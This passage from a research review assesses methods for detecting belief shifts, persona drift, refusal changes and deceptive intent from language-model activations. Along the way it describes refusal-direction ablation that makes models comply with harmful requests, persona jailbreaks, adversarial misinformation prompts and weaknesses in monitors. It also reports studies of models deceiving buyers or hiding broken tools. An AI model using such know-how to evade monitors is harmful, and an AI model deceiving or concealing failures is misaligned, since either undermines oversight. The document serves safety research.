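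At every sentence, they recorded the final-layer vector and reduced it to 40 principal components. They also asked the model a true-or-false question about the misinformation, which gave a belief score:

b = P(True) / ( P(True) + P(False) )

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.06 and "False" a probability of 0.54, the score is 0.1, a fairly firm rejection. Most trajectories either stayed near 0 or moved sharply to near 1.

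Carson and Reisizadeh then fitted a switching model with three regimes, which they call factual (scores below 0.2), transitional, and misinformed (scores above 0.8). The fitting uses only the activations, so these names are an interpretation. They do not report how often the active regime matched the score.

The switching model predicts vectors, so a separate trained network with two layers of 32 ReLU units converts each vector into a belief score. A trajectory counts as misinformed if its final score is above 0.5.

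### Results and baselines

They compared the switching model with a single linear rule and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent neural network. These are the results in their table:

| Language model | Method | R² for the next vector | Accuracy on final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Linear rule | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-70B | GRU | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70B | Switching model | 0.72 | 0.88 |
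| Gemma-7B-IT | Linear rule | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | GRU | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | Switching model | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The baselines score higher in the same paper's text than in its table. In the text, the linear rule has an R² of about 0.45, the GRU has an R² of 0.57 to 0.58, and the baselines' accuracies range from 0.62 to 0.78. The switching model's lead in accuracy is 0.20 in the table but could be as small as 0.07 based on the text.

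The GRU's weak performance is surprising in either version, because a GRU is flexible enough to imitate three linear rules and had roughly 75,000 training transitions from each language model. It may have needed better tuning.

More importantly, Carson and Reisizadeh do not report a comparison with a plain probe. The network that converts vectors to belief scores is a nonlinear probe, so the obvious baseline is to apply it to the current vector and assume that the belief will last. Probes can work well on similar tasks. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, a 2025 paper on persuasion in multi-turn conversations, linear probes identified when a person's mind changed.

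### Simulated shifts

Carson and Reisizadeh report that adversarial prompts greatly increased the learned probability of entering the misinformed regime. But their model uses the same transition matrix at every step, so it cannot represent an effect of the prompts. They may instead have counted the switches that followed adversarial prompts, which would be a finding about the data that is not captured by the model.

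Their simulations have a similar gap. Each run started from a vector typical of the factual regime and followed the fitted model forward. To imitate a poisoned text, they added small fixed displacements to the vector at chosen steps, with sizes estimated from real poisoned trajectories. The simulated belief scores then rose and leveled off much like the real ones. Without the displacements, the rapid shifts disappeared. To forecast a shift this way, an analyst would already need to know when the displacements will come and how large they will be.

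It is also unclear why a small push would have a lasting effect. With fixed transition probabilities, moving the vector does not make a switch more likely. If the factual regime shrinks displacements by a fifth at each step, a push of 2 falls to 0.66 after five steps. A recurrent switching model, in which the transition probabilities depend on the vector, could turn a push into a lasting change.

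To check the simulations, they compared the simulated and real final scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They found no significant difference (p > 0.3). With 100 trajectories of each kind, the gap could still be nearly 14 percentage points. For example, 60 percent of the real trajectories could end misinformed but only 47 percent of the simulated ones.

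### How early the forecasts came

Carson and Reisizadeh say they predicted the belief after 50 steps, but they don't say how many of those steps the switching model was given. If it was given all 50, its input already included the outcome, so the result was not a forecast.

The linear baseline's near-chance accuracies of 0.55 and 0.52 in the table suggest that its forecasts were made from the beginning of each trajectory. Under a stable linear rule, the effect of the starting point fades over time. If differences shrink by 10 percent at each step, only 0.5 percent of a difference remains after 50 steps, so a forecast from the beginning would be almost the same for every trajectory. A forecast from near the end should have been much more accurate, because most scores were close to 0 or 1 by then.

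This suggests that the forecasts looked many steps ahead, more plausibly from somewhere in the middle of a trajectory than from its start. At the start, the switching model had no information about the adversarial prompts to come, so an accuracy of 0.88 would be hard to explain unless the theme or the opening revealed the outcome. How useful a mid-trajectory forecast would be as a warning depends on its accuracy for trajectories whose belief scores had not yet risen, which Carson and Reisizadeh do not report.

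There may be little time to give a warning before a model's belief changes. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports tests of nine language models over three turns of persuasion. The first turn had the most effect and often changed the model's stance. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated beliefs early in ten rounds of persuasion, but their choices of action kept shifting as the conversation continued. An alarm just after the stated belief changed could therefore still prevent some harmful actions.

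### Prompts, topics and changes of mode

The adversarial prompts are part of the language model's input, so they affect its activations whether or not it accepts the claim. Suppose half of the trajectories are clean and stay factual, and 76 percent of the poisoned ones end misinformed. A detector that recognizes only the adversarial prompts, and predicts acceptance whenever it finds them, would be right 88 percent of the time. It would match Gemma's 85 percent if 70 percent of the poisoned trajectories ended misinformed. Carson and Reisizadeh do not report these shares.

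*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a detector can fail when two labels coincide in its training data. Language models learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer was always the answer the task called for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either one. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.006 in one model, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backward. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, but it also had more training data, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the labels.

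In the misinformation data, the labels "the text contains adversarial prompts" and "the model accepts the claim" tend to coincide. Texts with adversarial prompts in which the model resists the claim could distinguish the two labels.

A detector could also score well by recognizing only the theme of a claim. If a model accepted 88 percent of the claims on six themes and 12 percent on the other six, such a detector would be right 88 percent of the time. Testing on themes absent from the training data would expose this, but Carson and Reisizadeh do not say that they held any out. This is a concern because in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a probe trained on the first answers in a conversation seemed to track whether the model kept an answer, but in four of the language models this result did not hold up on new questions.

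Even a real change in the activations does not necessarily mean that the model's beliefs have changed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed conversations that Gemma had not written, in which a chatbot made unusual claims about its consciousness or about chakras. On questions about those topics, the probe began to rate false answers as more factual than true ones. Its ratings of answers to general science questions changed little.

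When two chatbots argued opposite sides in a conversation, the ratings flipped back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in belief. Science fiction stories produced much weaker shifts, so the subject matter alone does not explain the effect. A switching model could detect such a shift without showing whether the language model would repeat the claim in a different role.

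### What the belief score measures

The diagnostic question adds text to the conversation, which may change the model's answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to another experiment that inferred earlier beliefs from answers to later questions. The belief score measures how the model answers when asked, which may differ from what it would have said without the question.

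Other measures can also give different results for the same conversation. Tran compared four measures of confidence in Qwen2.5-7B. One of them, the probability the model assigned to its answer being true, is similar to the belief score. It hardly changed when the user repeated the question or agreed, but fell by 0.85 on average when the model replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one. The model's stated confidence declined over the conversation even when its accuracy did not, and the likelihood of its answers often rose on the same turns.

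A model's reasoning and its answers can disagree too. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models failed under pressure, they most often kept reasoning correctly but gave a wrong final answer. In such a case, a belief score based on answers would register a switch, while a regime-switching model fitted to the reasoning might correctly find none.

### A better experiment

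A better test would use the same adversarial prompts in conversations where the model resists and ones where it yields. An analyst could write the user's messages in advance and sample the model's replies many times. Even if a model yields only 10 percent of the time, 16 attempts have an 81 percent chance of including both outcomes.

The three explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | Detector of prompts | Detector of topics | Detector of the change |
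|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, model yields or resists | Cannot separate them | Cannot separate them | Separates them |
| Same theme, with or without adversarial prompts, model stays factual | False alarms with the prompts | Same result for both | No alarm for either |
| New themes | Still recognizes the prompts | Fails | Still works |

The activations have to come from the model's replies. Two runs with the same prompt have identical activations until the first randomly sampled word differs, so no detector could tell before then in which run the model will give in. After that, the words alone may reveal the outcome, so the comparison should include a classifier that reads only the transcript. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related design, with pairs of conversations in which the user makes the same false claim and the reply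 is either candid or sycophantic. Sampled replies would be better for testing a monitor, because they show what the model itself does under pressure.

Activations would be most useful when the transcript does not reveal the change. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten AI agents discussed factual questions for 16 rounds. When three of the agents pushed a false answer, the others gave that answer in private after 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. When only one agent pushed a false answer, 44.8 percent of the others ended on it, so both yielding and resisting were common. Several of the models have open weights, so an analyst could repeat these discussions with them and record the activations.

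The experiment also needs conversations with an extra turn but no pressure, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that after a neutral remark from the user, an early version of OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46 percent of the verdicts planted in its previous replies.

Finally, the analyst should hold out whole themes and report accuracy at each step. Twelve themes may be too few. If accuracy varied between themes with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over twelve would be uncertain by about ±0.1, which is larger than the smallest lead consistent with the published baselines.

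### Replications

No one appears to have published a replication. Harrasse and colleagues cite the study but tested their own switching model only on reasoning problems. Carson presented the work at a workshop in 2025, and as of June 2026 Carson's website listed no follow-up. It is also unknown whether the result holds for current models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 7B from early 2024. Lampinen and colleagues found larger shifts in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 than in smaller versions, which suggests that size could matter.

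Carson and Reisizadeh withheld the fitted weights because others might use them to search for prompts that manipulate a model's beliefs. They released only aggregate statistics and a protocol for adversarial testing. Researchers replicating the work could fit new weights with little computation, since recording the activations took about three hours per language model and the PCA and fitting took less than two hours of CPU time. Collecting enough conversations in which the same prompts lead to different outcomes would be harder.

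## Detecting changes of persona and refusal

A switching model suits changes of persona and refusal only if the activations move between separate states instead of varying continuously, stay in each state for several steps, and change from one step to the next by a different rule in each state. No one appears to have published a switching or hidden Markov model fitted to activations from persona or refusal data, so the evidence on these requirements is indirect.

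*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a regime-switching analysis of refusal. Its model estimates the probabilities of normal answers, refusal and a third state at each turn, and these states correspond to labels on the conversation. The probability of the third state stayed near 0.5 even in turns labeled as belonging to it. The paper interprets this as a sign of a graded tendency near a transition rather than a stable mode.

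### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues calculated the Assistant Axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. They discarded the replies that did not express the role, then subtracted the roles' average activations from the default assistant's.

Principal component analysis of the role vectors alone gave a similar direction. The first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer, and the default assistant lay very close to one end of this component. Roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models. The axis is therefore a major dimension of persona, not just a product of the subtraction that defines it.

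The persona components that Lu and colleagues found explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activity during replies to ordinary users. The rest probably reflects content and syntax, so PCA on ordinary conversations could easily lose the information about persona.

The clamping that kept Qwen's replies measured in the conversation about consciousness, which Lu and colleagues call activation capping, follows this rule:

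h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed along that axis. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the rule adds 2 along the axis. It leaves readings above 5 unchanged. Capping activations in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

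The best τ for capping would be a poor alarm threshold because it would raise too many false alarms to be useful. Lu and colleagues set it close to the default assistant's average reading, so if those readings spread evenly around their average, about half of ordinary replies would fall below it. This is acceptable for capping because a small correction to an ordinary reply does little harm.

### Drift or a jump

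If the reading slides gradually along the axis, a monitor can just track it, but sudden jumps between stable levels would favor a regime-switching model. Lu and colleagues plot the average reading over 100 conversations in each domain, and it falls gradually in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. But averaging can make sudden jumps look gradual. Suppose the reading in every conversation drops from 10 to 0 in a single turn, which is equally likely to be any from the 2nd to the 11th. The average then falls by 1 per turn over those turns.

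Their individual conversations are more informative. In several, the reading declines slowly, which favors a continuous monitor, although an abrupt switch can also produce a slow decline.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. The model kept many of the assistant's features when it played a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. At the middle of the three layers they studied, the assistant shared 44 features with these personas but only seven with characters in stories. A role-played persona therefore seems to be partly an addition to the assistant, which makes two cleanly separate regimes less likely.

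Danilov and colleagues also identified features that separate the detached assistant from what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model fully inhabits a role or story. When users expressed strong emotion, the default assistant sometimes entered this mode and its replies became theatrical. Gemma entered the mode immediately, whereas Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. A detector that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on another.

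Features of this kind can make a change look more abrupt than it is. In the autoencoders for Gemma, each feature is exactly zero until its input passes a threshold, so a smooth change in the activations can make a feature appear suddenly.

An exploratory forum post argues that models break instructions abruptly, based on 26 conversations with Llama 3.1 70B. In 14 conversations the model had to avoid contractions, and in the other 12 the user tried to jailbreak it. The model broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and the post classifies 20 of these failures as sharp, most often around turn 10. Activations from the failures also formed tighter clusters than those from compliant conversations.

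This is weak evidence for regimes. The recordings come from every fifth turn, so a drift lasting four turns could look like a jump. The first violation is abrupt whatever happens inside the model, because a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't. The three clusters of failures have 16, 4 and 1 members, and every jailbreak conversation ended in failure, so there are no successes to compare with. The post presents its conclusions as hypotheses.

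In long coding sessions, a model's persona may change before monitoring has properly begun. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied the context of real sessions at several points and asked each copy questions such as which programming language it liked best. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answers matched the assistant's usual manner. For 17 of 23 language models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after a real session than after filler text of the same length. In one session of 9,643 steps, the gap was present at all 12 positions tested, including the earliest.

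A monitor that took its baseline from the start of such a session might detect no later switch. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so Ding and colleagues may have measured a response to coding material in general. One short exchange that restated the expected manner restored it in nearly all the models they measured.

### How long a persona lasts

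Lu and colleagues could predict axis readings well from the user's latest message, which suggests that a persona may last only because the conversation stays on the same subject. For example, one of their jailbreaks told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the reading dropped. Later requests for practical explanations brought the reading back to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials, although it had consistently given unethical answers earlier.

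Drift can occur without a human user pushing for it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. But each side kept receiving new messages from the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drift would have persisted without them.

An analyst could test whether a persona persists by sending the same neutral messages after two histories, one in which the persona has drifted and one in which it has not. If the two persona readings stay apart for several turns, the persona persists. If they converge immediately, the previous regime adds little information beyond the current message.

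It is also unknown whether personas follow different linear rules. Suppose two regimes share the matrix A and noise covariance Σ and differ only in their offsets, by Δ = b₂ − b₁. If e = z(t+1) − A z(t) − b₁ is regime 1's prediction error, the evidence for regime 2 at each step is

log[ f₂ / f₁ ] = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − Δ/2)

This is a linear function of two successive vectors. A linear probe that reads both vectors could learn it, and a cumulative sum could add up the evidence over time. The switching model would then have little advantage beyond needing fewer labels. To check, an analyst could fit a shared matrix with separate offsets to labeled replies, then test whether separate matrices predict new replies better.

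### When a fixed probe misreads

The best evidence for regimes comes from probes whose readings reverse during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false answers to science questions in an empty context. They then told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. On new science questions, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The readings of a similar probe for ethics also reversed.

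A switching model could correct such a reading by weighing what the score means in each regime:

P(true) = Σ_k p_k · P(true | score, regime k)

where p_k is the filtered probability of regime k. Suppose a certain score means a 90 percent chance of truth in the ordinary regime but only 10 percent in the role-play regime. If the filter gives role-play a probability of 0.7, the corrected chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A fixed probe would still report 0.9.

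For opposite day, though, Lampinen and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They trained a new probe on examples from both contexts, which gave them a direction that did not depend on whether the answers were reversed. The same probe's readings reversed in the conversations about consciousness and chakras, but only on those topics. A regime that reversed every reading would correct those readings but make the ones on general science wrong. The correction would have to depend on both the regime and the topic, which the formula above does not allow.

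Lampinen and colleagues also took their readings while the model processed a yes-or-no answer to a question they had added. Ordinary conversations don't include such questions, so we don't yet know whether regimes fitted to activations from those conversations would show when a probe has reversed.

### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the classic account of refusal. They averaged a model's activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, taken at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. The difference between the averages gave candidate directions, from which they chose the most effective. With r as this direction scaled to length 1, they erased it from every vector x:

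x ← x − r (r·x)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction from the models' activations made them comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

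These interventions show that the direction influences refusal, but not that it responds only to refusal. The two sets of instructions differ both in whether they are harmful and in how the model responds, so a high reading could mean that the model represents the request as harmful, even if it is about to comply.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of response, including refusals on safety grounds and replies to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. These directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, a probe along one direction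 registers only half of a shift along another.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions changed how often the model refused by a similar amount. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features common to all refusals, plus others that affect the style. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but several other kinds of refusal still occurred at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. One regime could therefore cover most refusals, but a probe trained only on safety examples might miss some.

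The single-direction account fits reasoning models less well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that erasing a direction made four of them more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered their performance on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent.

Persona also affects whether a model refuses. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward a compliant persona, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. More than half of the replies became incoherent, so the lack of a refusal often did not mean the model had switched to a coherent harmful mode. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a monitor that tracks only the axis could miss a change in refusal.

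Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts on refusal in the late layers. They base this partly on the finding that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8 percent. But they had also added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there largely undid their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect, as expected, since layer 18 comes before the addition. It is more informative that adding the refusal direction helped at late layers but not at layer 14.

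### One early decision or a lasting state

In ordinary chat models, much of the computation behind a refusal happens before the reply starts. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a request about making a bomb into a matching request about making a cake. Some of the copies made the model refuse the cake request. Across 40 such pairs, the effect peaked in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word, then weakened toward the end of the prompt.

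*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a probe on the last token before the reply predicted jailbreak success with an AUC of 0.971 to 0.976. The data covered 50 requests in each of six states, five of them based on personality traits. If the same requests appeared in every state and in both training and testing, the probe could have partly learned which requests succeed. The result still suggests that the outcome is often largely settled before the model writes its first word.

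Such an early decision gives a switching model little evidence to use. In a conversation, each new message brings a new decision, and a refusal may take only a sentence or two. Reading late layers during the reply may also add little information. In 17 refusals examined in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), "sorry" became the top candidate for the next word only at layer 22 or 23. A detector that reads those layers may only be picking up the next word slightly before it appears.

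Reasoning models provide better evidence for a lasting state. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) applied a refusal probe at every token while models reasoned about harmful requests. In models with poor safety training, the refusal score rose, stayed high for much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the final tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. Disabling 3 percent of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score, reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10 percent.

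The high plateau may partly reflect recognition of harm, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to other requests. The probe could therefore have learned to separate the topics. Topic doesn't explain the drop, because the request stays the same. The fixed tokens that close the reasoning don't explain it either, since the drop was absent for harmless requests.

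Even this switch may be detectable without a switching model. It happens at a known place, so a monitor can compare the probe's score there with its average score during the reasoning. The check can also finish before the user sees any of the answer. A pipeline with one vector per sentence might record the whole drop as a single step.

### Detectors that read internal states

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO that reads activations across a range of layers and tokens in the prompt. In these models, text that an attacker adds after a harmful request cannot change the activations already computed for the request. SALO detected more than 85 percent of attacks that append optimized text and more than 97 percent of attacks from AutoDAN, another automated method. Its threshold allowed a 10 percent false positive rate on harmless prompts written to look suspicious. SALO recognizes harmful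 requests but does not detect a change in the model's mode.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) has the same limitation. It found internal patterns that separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones even in models not trained to refuse.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) provides some evidence that changes over the course of a prompt matter. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty about the next token throughout the prompt, at several layers. Average uncertainty separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly, but its upward or downward trend separated them better, especially in the middle layers. However, two of the three models were base versions of Llama and Gemma, so in those models the trend cannot reflect trained refusal. The researchers also did not check whether the prompts produced harmful replies.

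TrajGuard monitors the reply instead, and it resembles a simple two-regime model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, fitted one Gaussian to activations from harmless instructions and another to those from harmful ones. At each new token they calculate

d_B − d_M

where d_B and d_M are the squared distances from the harmless and harmful averages, scaled by each group's covariance. Apart from a constant, this equals twice the log ratio of the two densities, 2 log[f_M / f_B]. A Gaussian hidden Markov model would use the same evidence, then combine it with switching probabilities. TrajGuard replaces these probabilities with moving averages and triggers an alert after three consecutive high scores. A language model then checks the text. If it finds nothing wrong, the score resets.

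The system blocked an average of 95 percent of attacks across 12 kinds of attack and four language models, with false positives below 1.5 percent. These figures include the second check, so they do not measure how well the activation score works alone.

The average trajectories started near the harmless region and moved toward the harmful one. Vicuna 7B crossed the threshold almost immediately, while Llama 2 7B took more than 37 tokens. Liu and colleagues interpret this as gradual drift, but averaging replies that jumped abruptly at different times could produce the same pattern. As with SafeDream, the false-positive test included harmless requests but not attacks that the model resisted.

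### A trial against probes

A direct test needs conversations in which the time of the switch is known independently of the activations. An analyst could create them with activation capping, by starting scripted conversations with Qwen 3 32B with the cap on and lifting it at a randomly chosen turn. The cap acts on layers 46 to 53, so lifting it would affect activations recorded at layer 32 only through the words the model writes next. Control runs would use the same user messages but leave the cap on.

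The persona can't switch before the cap is lifted, but it may switch later or not at all. Several raters who see only the text should therefore mark when it changes. For refusal, the analyst could sample repeatedly, as in the experiment proposed for false beliefs, and mark the turn at which the model first complies in each run.

The trial would go as follows:

1. Divide the conversations by topic, so that no topic appears in more than one part of the trial.
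2. Fit the regimes to unlabeled conversations, without using the raters' marks.
3. Name the regimes on a separate labeled set by finding which ones are more common after the marked switches. Add up the filtered probabilities of those regimes to get an alarm score.
4. Train a linear probe on the same labeled set. Use it both alone and with a cumulative sum.
5. Set every detector's threshold so that 1 percent of a further set of ordinary conversations trigger an alarm at any point.
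6. On new conversations, compare the share of switches detected and the detection delay. Count a missed switch as a delay that lasts until the end of the conversation, or a detector that catches only the easy cases will seem fast.

The raw Assistant Axis reading and a classifier that uses only the transcript should go through the same steps. So should a probe that uses two successive vectors, because it could detect a change of offset without modeling regimes.

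The unlabeled set should contain changes of persona at a realistic rate. If half of its conversations contain drift, a persona regime will be easier to find than it would be in practice. When drift is rare, the regime-switching model may use all of its regimes for topics and sentence types. The analyst could repeat the fit with different proportions of drifted conversations to see how rare drift must be before the persona regime disappears.

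About 200 test conversations with switches would be enough to detect a large difference between two detectors. Suppose 15 percent of all switches are caught only by the first detector and 5 percent only by the second. The first detector's ten-point lead is about 3.2 standard errors with 200 conversations, but only 1.6 with 50. Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more data, since at a rate of 1 percent even 2,000 ordinary conversations would produce only about 20 false alarms.

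The comparison should also vary the number of labeled conversations, for example from 10 to 400. A switching model is most likely to beat the probe with a cumulative sum when there are only 10, because it needs labels only to name its regimes. If the probe does as well with 10, there is little reason to fit regimes for persona or refusal.

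## Detecting deceptive contexts

A successful lie looks like an honest answer in the transcript, whereas a refusal is visible and readers can often agree on roughly when a persona changed. To test a deception detector, an analyst first has to establish that the language model was deceiving, and fitting a switching model doesn't make that easier.

### Context, intention and falsehood

Suppose a language model is selling a used car with a brake fault, and a buyer asks about the brakes. A detector could look for three different things:

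- **Context:** The situation invites deception, because the model earns more if the buyer doesn't learn about the fault.
- **Intention:** The model chooses its answer in order to make the buyer believe that the brakes are sound.
- **Falsehood:** The answer is untrue.

An incentive to deceive, a false statement and deception can each occur without the others. A model with an incentive to hide a car's faulty brakes may still admit the fault. It may also say the brakes are sound because it relied on an incorrect service record. And it can deceive with a true statement, such as that the car passed its last inspection.

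*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, and contrasts it with conditioned responses. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* illustrates how a system can produce deceptive outputs without intending to deceive. Its example is a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it, so a quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact. Jayabahu found something similar in two models trained to lie to rivals. Each had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, which was false in 46.5 percent of trials for one model and 53.5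 percent for the other.

A regime is most likely to capture the context, which can last for a whole conversation and affect the activations at every step. An intention could have its own regime if it lasts and changes how the activations evolve. Falsehood is a poor target for detection because it depends on facts outside the model. If a model says "the brakes are sound" based on a service record, its activations can be identical whether the record is right or wrong. A detector could instead look for statements that the model represents as false, but it would also flag many statements in fiction.

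Activations can reveal a risky context even when its wording does not. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice, using a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. This technique, inoculation prompting, makes the bad behavior less likely to appear without the prompt. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time when the original prompt was restored.

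The researchers then tried many other system prompts and measured how similar the activations just before each reply were to the average from training. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 for the 7B models and 0.77 for the 14B models. For similarity of wording, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51. When the trained-in trait was a harmless one, writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations and slightly negative for wording.

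This method predicts which contexts bring a trait back, but not what the model will do in a particular reply. It also requires activations from the training context, so the analyst has to know about the trait already. It uses only the similarity to one reference vector, without regimes.

### Whether deception lasts

A regime-switching model fitted without labels could find a regime for deceptive intention only if the deception persists over several steps and changes how the activations evolve enough to affect the fit.

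A deceptive regime may not persist, because a lie can take only one sentence. If a fifty-sentence report is honest except for one invented result, a filter that receives one vector per sentence would get only one observation from the deceptive regime, however serious the consequences. Other deception lasts longer. The auditor in *LH-Deception* (2025) reviews whole interactions after they end to catch inconsistencies that only appear across turns.

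The best evidence for persistence comes from Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*. They put four reasoning models in situations where deception would help them, such as bluffing at cards or selling a defective car, without telling them to deceive. The state of the game determined whether an action counted as deceptive. At selected sentences in each reasoning trace, they sampled 50 continuations and measured how many ended in deception.

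This share often stayed flat for a long stretch, then jumped by more than 30 percentage points at a single sentence. In deceptive traces, the first such jump came on average 57 to 67 percent of the way through, depending on the model. At the models' average trace lengths, that leaves roughly 15 to 29 sentences after the jump, enough for a filter to accumulate evidence. But only 16 to 58 percent of the deceptive traces contained a jump. In the rest, the share may have risen gradually or been high from the start.

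*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) found less persistence. Models were asked to choose between honesty and deception in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. When Gemma 3 4B had to answer after every sentence of its reasoning, its runs of deceptive answers were shorter than its runs of honest ones, even in traces that ended in deception. However, the models were recommending deception rather than deceiving anyone. The study also measured runs only where reasoning had changed the answer, which favors short runs.

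*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave a Qwen3-14B agent tasks that it could not complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken. The agent either reported the problem or hid it. For each run, the researchers averaged the activations from all steps before the first one that showed which it did. A detector trained on these averages from 1,500 runs and tested on 500 had an AUC of 0.894. When the averages left out the last seven of those steps, the AUC was 0.904.

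Eight detectors were each trained on a window ending at a different distance from the outcome, and all eight scored higher on the most distant window than on the nearest. This could mean that they can give warning seven steps ahead, but only runs with at least eight earlier steps have the most distant window, and those runs may be easier to classify. The same problem affects the rise in average AUC from 0.512 after the agent's first step to 0.800 after its tenth. Averaging over runs could also hide abrupt switches within individual runs.

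### Whether deception changes the dynamics

Lying may share nearly all its computation with honest role-play. To write a liar's dialogue, a language model has to work out what the character knows, what the listener believes, and which falsehood would be convincing. It has to do the same work to lie to a user. The two could therefore share a regime, in which case a regime-switching model could not distinguish them.

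Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a test from a popular honesty benchmark in which the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach. When the President asked about the breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction for a user who understood it as fiction.

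Merrill and Srivastava provide some evidence that change over time carries information about deception. They trained classifiers to predict the jumps in four situations and tested them in a fifth. Those based on words transferred poorly, but those based on how attention shifted between sentences did better. This does not show that the residual stream follows a different linear rule during deception, which nobody appears to have tested.

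Yuan and colleagues argue that deceptive states are inherently less stable than honest ones, because resampling a reply or adding noise to the activations reversed deceptive choices more often. In a switching model, this could appear as a deceptive regime with low persistence. But part of the difference would arise even if deceptive states were not inherently less stable. If a model chose at random with an 80 percent chance of honesty, resampling would reverse 80 percent of its deceptive choices and 20 percent of its honest ones. When the models answered without reasoning, honesty was the more likely choice in about 80 percent of cases.

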